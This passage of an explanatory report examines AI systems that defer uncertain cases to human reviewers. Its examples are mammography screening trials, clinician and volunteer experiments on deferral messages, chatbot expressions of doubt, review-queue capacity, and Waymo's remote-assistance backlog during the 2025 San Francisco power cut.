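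Sorting would probably have lost few cancers. Lång and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. In their AI group, 85% of the detected cancers were in women with a score of 10, whose scans were still read by two radiologists. If the cancers that only a second radiologist catches are spread across the scores in the same way, sorting would lose about 0.07 cancers per 1,000 women. The full AI group instead found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women than the control group.

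The radiologists in the AI group had three kinds of help besides the sorting. They knew the risk score of each examination. For scores of 8 and above, they could display marks on suspicious areas after first looking at the examination without the marks. They also had instructions to recall the 1% of women with the highest risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

Knowing the risk score may have made the radiologists more careful with high-risk images and less inclined to recall women with low-risk ones. Lång and colleagues designed the trial to make use of this effect. Because the effect depends on the score, some of the extra detection may be an indirect benefit of sorting. But the trial gave the scores, marks and instructions to the same group, so its results can't separate the effect of the scores from that of the other two. That would take more groups, such as one with sorting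 but no marks.

Other studies suggest that AI's help with detection matters. Hernström and colleagues describe a Spanish study of 11,998 women in which two radiologists used AI for every examination, without sorting. On ordinary mammograms, detection rose from 5.7 to 8.1 cancers per 1,000 women, but recalls also rose, from 6.2% to 6.6%. The study compared results with those of earlier patients, which is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. In two other studies, from Sweden and Hungary, AI combined with one radiologist found only 4% to 5% more cancers than double reading. Hernström and colleagues suggest that MASAI's larger gain may come from different software or from showing radiologists the AI's findings while they read.

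Software can also add to the cases that people discuss. In the Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, one arrangement added AI as a third reader alongside two radiologists. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, any examination above a set risk score went to the consensus meeting, even if neither radiologist had selected it, and this worked better than conventional reading. A high risk score could therefore reopen a case that the radiologists considered settled, whereas deferral sends a case to people because the software's result is uncertain.

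MASAI also gives evidence of what people add to the software's judgement. Among the first 40,000 women in the AI group, the software flagged 490 as having the highest risk. The radiologists recalled 189 of them and found cancer in 136. Recalling all 490 automatically would have sent another 301 women for further tests. Some of them may have had a cancer that the radiologists missed, but most of these tests would probably have been unnecessary.

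Leaving mammograms with scores of 1 to 7 unread would have removed about two thirds of the remaining readings and missed six of the 244 cancers found. But in Sweden, radiologists also recall women who have reported a symptom such as a lump when the mammogram can't safely be called normal. Such symptoms accounted for 114 of the 440 recalls among women with scores of 1 to 9. Software that analyzes only the image would need another way to refer these women to a radiologist.

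### Moving the system elsewhere

MASAI tested one AI system and one type of mammography machine in one country. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026), the radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez adds that the trial's radiologists had moderate to high experience, so the results may not carry over to less experienced ones. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review written before the interval-cancer results, argues that a new programme can't assume the software will match its average accuracy in earlier studies. The review's pooled AUROC for software working alone is about 89%, but its estimate for a new setting ranges from 73% to 96%.

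A threshold chosen using past cases may need adjusting for new ones. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a test of Google's mammography software in Britain's National Health Service. On 115,973 past mammograms, the software found 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, and cleared nearly as many healthy women. The researchers then ran it on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect anyone's care. The new data differed enough from the old that they had to reset the threshold. If the software had been choosing which cases to pass to radiologists, the old threshold could have sent them too many or too few.

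The percentage cut in radiologists' total workload may also be smaller than the percentage cut in readings. Lång and colleagues estimate that the 36,886 readings saved among the first 80,000 women would have taken one radiologist 4.6 months, assuming 50 readings an hour. But *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, a Norwegian study, calculates that halving the number of readings would have only a low to moderate effect on the total workload at breast centres. A reading takes 30 to 60 seconds, and radiologists at these centres also examine women with symptoms or suspicious findings.

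### Beyond breast screening

Software can also sort ordinary chest X-rays. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* reviews systems that clear normal images without a radiologist. On average, they cleared 42% of the images, but the share ranged from 15% to 99.8%, depending largely on how many of the patients were likely to be ill. In one study of more than half a million real cases, 55% of the images were cleared. The systems detected 97.8% of abnormal images on average. These figures measure how accurately software can sort X-rays, but not whether patients do better when radiologists read only the rest.

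*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI assistance for doctors, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, where randomised trials have tested software that flags suspicious findings. As with PRAIM, a benefit from such software doesn't show that passing uncertain cases to people helps.

None of these studies tests a language model, and the results don't transfer easily to one. Screening software answers the same question about every image, and its designers can set the threshold using thousands of cases with known outcomes. A chatbot that gives medical advice or handles complaints gets many different questions, and people may never check whether its answers were right.

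MASAI also started from a process in which two radiologists read every examination, so the trial could save work just by removing the second reading where it added little. A company whose chatbot already answers every question alone would instead have to hire people or give its staff more work to handle the deferred questions. Deferral would then have to prevent enough errors to pay for their time.

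## What people do with the cases a machine leaves undecided

Deferral helps only if the person who receives a case decides it well and soon enough for the decision to matter. Simulations based on old decisions can't test either condition.

### Clinicians who know the software has abstained

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested whether people decide a deferred case as they would have without software. They had 259 clinicians from nine US states read about real patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure. The cause can be pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of these, or something else, so the clinicians decided separately whether to give each patient antibiotics, diuretics and steroids.

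Every clinician judged three patients alone and then six with software that scored the likelihood of each cause. One group of 125 saw all the scores. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of scores that were likely to mislead. The researchers chose which 28 of the 135 predictions to replace by looking at the true diagnoses, which no real system could do, and included a few correct predictions to imitate an imperfect system. This design tests how people respond to a deferral separately from how well the software picks doubtful cases.

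| | Without software | All predictions shown | Misleading predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the software was mostly wrong: correct decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Where the software was mostly right: correct decisions | 76% | 81% | 83% |

The middle two rows also cover the decisions where the software was mostly wrong. In the last row, both groups that had the software saw its predictions.

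Wrong predictions led clinicians to give more unneeded treatments and miss more needed ones. Withholding those predictions eliminated the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed as many needed treatments as when they saw the wrong predictions. Jabbour and colleagues note that in respiratory failure, missing a treatment may be more dangerous than giving an unnecessary one.

Everyone judged the cases without software first, but it seems unlikely that clinicians simply treated less as the survey went on, because missed treatments became slightly rarer when the software was right. A better reason for caution is that the researchers had named diagnostic accuracy, not treatment, as their main outcome. That accuracy recovered almost completely after a deferral, to 62% compared with 63% without software. Missed diagnoses rose from 39% to 46%, but this could be due to chance.

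Overall, clinicians still did best with deferral. If all 135 predictions count equally, the figures in the table imply that clinicians were right about 73% of the time on their own, 75% when shown every prediction, and 77% with deferral. A system that had to find its own errors would do worse, because it would show more wrong predictions and withhold more correct ones.

One possible reason that deferrals led to undertreatment is that clinicians took them as a sign that the condition was absent, although they had to confirm beforehand that deferrals did not mean this. Another is that the conditions with scores may have come to mind more easily. A clinician who sees a high score for pneumonia and a deferral for heart failure might settle on pneumonia without considering heart failure further. In that case, the problem would come from deferring only part of a patient's diagnosis.

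Experience with such software may help. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used it and by 2 points among those who had. But the experienced clinicians were also older and more likely to be physicians, and the study was too small to compare the two groups reliably.

### What to tell the reviewer

A deferral can also improve people's decisions. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 people whether photos from automatic cameras in the Serengeti showed an animal. The researchers chose 80 photos on which the model had deferred, so that its best guess was right for exactly half. Participants didn't know that the model had deferred on every photo. They saw each photo with a notice that the model had deferred, the model's prediction, both or neither.

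| Share of correct answers | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| No notice of deferral | 58.4% | about 56% |
| Notice of deferral | 61.9% | about 59% |

The right-hand column is calculated from the published averages. The notice raised accuracy by about three points, and the prediction lowered it by about two and a half.

The prediction did harm because people and the model tended to struggle with the same photos. Without seeing the model's answer, people agreed with it 70% of the time when it was right and 45% of the time when it was wrong, which left less room for a correct prediction to help than for a wrong one to mislead. Showing the prediction without the notice raised accuracy by 5.1 points on the photos the model got right and lowered it by 8.7 points, to below 50%, on those it got wrong.

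This is a reason to hide the machine's doubtful guess at least until the reviewer has decided. Similarly, radiologists in PRAIM saw an alert only after they had judged the mammogram unsuspicious.

It is less clear why the notice helped. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people concentrated harder once they knew a photo was difficult, but they didn't measure how long people took. If that explanation is right, the benefit might fade for a reviewer who sees the same notice on every case, unlike in the experiment, where only half the photos had one.

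The two experiments gave conflicting results on whether people do better or worse after a deferral, and they differ in too many ways to say why. One deferred a whole question to members of the public, while the other deferred part of a patient's diagnosis to professionals. Bondi and colleagues doubt that the pattern they found will hold for other tasks or for experts, so a designer would have to test the exact message on the people who will receive it.

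Even with the best message, people got only 62% of these photos right. Individual volunteers who had labelled the full collection were right about 96% of the time. The two groups were different people, and the 80 photos were somewhat harder than the typical deferred photo, but the gap is large. A designer who assumed that reviewers would be 96% accurate on deferred cases would defer far too many.

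### Words of doubt in a chatbot's answer

A chatbot can express doubt in the answer itself. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) describes experiments in which people saw an AI system's answers and chose whether to rely on each one or look up the answer themselves. They relied on the system nearly 90% of the time when it sounded confident, but only about 10% of the time when it sounded doubtful. A plain "The answer is (A)" had the same effect as a confident phrase.

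People also learned from experience. When Marvin's wording matched its accuracy, they relied on 99% of its confident answers and about 1% of its doubtful ones after about 20 rounds. When Marvin had been overconfident, their decisions remained worse even after several rounds of well-calibrated answers, and they began to rely on doubtful answers when they shouldn't have.

Lower reliance is useful only if the answers marked as doubtful are more likely to be wrong than the rest. Suppose a chatbot gets 20 of 100 answers wrong, and users accept 90% of plain answers and 10% of doubtful ones. If it never expresses doubt, they accept 18 wrong answers. If it adds "I'm not sure" to 25 answers, including 15 of the wrong ones, they accept 6 wrong answers. If it adds the phrase to 25 answers at random, they still accept about 14 wrong answers, and they needlessly look up many correct ones.

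Marvin's users could also look things up, which isn't always possible. People may also respond less predictably when they use a tool at work. *Missing Pieces* (2024), a field study of gig drivers using an AI decision aid, tested several ways of showing uncertainty. The different presentations had no uniform effect, though the researchers had expected ranges to lower trust and reliance.

### What silence tells the reviewer

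An "undecided" answer is still information about a case, because a system doesn't leave cases undecided at random. In an invented example, software screens 1,000 patients, 100 of whom are ill.

| Output | Patients | Ill | Share who are ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ill" | 80 | 70 | 88% |
| Undecided | 100 | 25 | 25% |
| "Healthy" | 820 | 5 | 0.6% |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

An undecided patient is two and a half times as likely to be ill as the average patient. But a reviewer who is used to alarms may notice only that there wasn't one, and so group the undecided patients with those the machine called healthy. Only 3% of the 920 people in that group are ill. A reviewer who took "undecided" to mean "probably nothing" and sent the undecided patients home would miss a quarter of all the ill patients.

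In another system, "undecided" might mean the condition is less likely than average. When firearms examiners answered "inconclusive", that was evidence that the bullets came from different guns. A reviewer can't guess whether an undecided answer makes the condition more or less likely, so the software should show how often past undecided cases turned out to be positive. Laboratories already calculate this rate for doubtful thyroid samples.

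The opposite mistake is to treat every answered case as safe. Someone who has seen a system return "undecided" may conclude that it does so whenever its answer would be wrong. In the example, five ill patients are among the 820 whom the software labels healthy, and nobody would check them again. Marvin's users trusted plain answers as much as confident ones, which suggests that people readily make this inference. Checking a random sample of answered cases would at least show how common such errors are.

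### More undecided cases than reviewers

A system that defers the right cases to skilled reviewers can still fail if it defers more than they can handle. Bondi and colleagues allowed for this by capping deferrals at 1% of photos. They estimated that reviewers would then need at most three hours a month instead of 302.

Suppose a system handles 10,000 cases a day and a team can review 500. If the system leaves 5% undecided, the team is fully occupied. If it leaves 8% undecided, the team receives 800 cases a day and 300 go unreviewed. After five days the backlog is 1,500 cases, or three days' work. If the rate then returns to 5%, the backlog stops growing but never clears, because new cases take up all the team's time. If the team instead hurries through all 800, each case gets five eighths of the usual time, and reviewers will probably make errors at a higher rate.

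A monthly average can hide a backlog. Suppose a system handles 10,000 cases a day and the review team can clear 500, or 5%. If the system leaves 4% undecided for 20 days and then 7% for ten, the average is exactly 5%. But 200 cases are left over on each of the last ten days, so 2,000 are waiting by the end of the month. The team had spare time during the first 20 days, but those cases hadn't arrived yet.

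The average number of undecided cases is most misleading when many cases become uncertain for the same reason. If each of 10,000 daily cases had an independent 5% chance of being undecided, the total would fall between about 457 and 543 on 95% of days, and a team that could review 600 would almost never fall behind. Real cases are rarely independent, since a new scanner or a new kind of fraud can affect thousands at once. Suppose the system leaves 40% undecided on one day in a hundred and 5% on the rest. The long-run average rises only to 5.35%, but on that one day the team receives 4,000 cases and can't review 3,400 of them.

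The designer has to decide in advance what happens to those 3,400. Letting them wait adds to the cost of a review, so the machine should answer more cases itself. In the earlier example, a review cost 1, an error cost 10, and the threshold was 85%. If waiting raises the cost of a review to 3, the threshold falls to 65%.

Lowering the machine's confidence threshold when the review queue is long is sensible if reviewers are just busy. But if the queue is long because something unusual has happened, the machine's confidence may be wrong too, and a lower threshold would then make it answer more cases when it is least reliable. Sending reviewers the most dangerous cases first requires only that the machine estimate the stakes correctly, even if it would get the answer wrong.

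### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's driverless taxis in the city treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that they can go. Unlike a mammogram, which can wait safely in a queue, a car obstructs traffic while it waits at an intersection for an answer.

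According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave California's transport regulator, traffic lights began to fail around noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests rose well above normal and staff could not keep up, so answers slowed. Some cars stood at dark intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

The connection takes about a quarter of a second or less each way, so the limit was the number of people available to answer. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. The number may have been different on the night of the power cut. One assistant for every 43 cars is enough if few cars need help at once, but the power cut gave hundreds of cars the same reason to request it.

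Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer that fit the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. In over 96% of these stops, the car then drove on by itself. Some stops were unrelated to dark signals, and Waymo lists heavy traffic and erratic drivers among the other causes. The company at first declined to release the number of stops, as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported.

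*Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of cars standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. According to an analysis on the website of Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, some robotaxis were blocking others. An assistant may then have to move one car before another can leave, which is difficult if the system handles each car's request separately. A stopped car can also delay the cars behind it.

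The city's account is more serious. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) counts 42 reported incidents with driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold.

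The city acknowledges that its records can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut. The confirmation backlog also didn't cause every incident. Firefighters found a Waymo in their way at the damaged substation at about 2:20 p.m., well before the surge in requests.

Fortune (2025) quoted Philip Koopman, a self-driving car safety expert, who called the event an "operational management failure" rather than an apparent software failure in the cars. The cars that waited for confirmation were following their instructions. Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks when it had fewer cars, and said they had worked in smaller power cuts. It also said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. That is a good record per crossing, but it is little help in judging a backlog that built up within an hour and blocked particular streets.

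Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals. It can also mark an area as having a power cut, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. At a March 2026 city hearing, reported in KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), the company said it had improved staffing for major incidents, but gave no number of extra staff. It didn't commit to connecting its software to the city's "avoid the area" notices. A state law gave companies until July 1, 2026 to let emergency workers reach a human operator by hotline within 30 seconds, but this requirement doesn't address the cars' own requests.

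Marking an area lets the cars decide more for themselves, which reduces the assistants' work. Whether this is safe depends on how often an assistant would have told a car to wait, and Waymo's accounts of the power cut don't include that figure. Data on remote help are scarce across the industry. None of the seven companies Senator Ed Markey questioned disclosed how often their assistants intervene, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

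The change also applies only to power cuts, and other events can stop many cars at once. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, reported in November that several cars had caused traffic jams because they couldn't get through flooded streets. Less than a week later, Waymo announced that it would pause rides across the Bay Area before the next storms arrived (ABC News, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, 2026). Taking the cars off the road in advance keeps many difficult cases from arising at once, but it leaves riders without the service.
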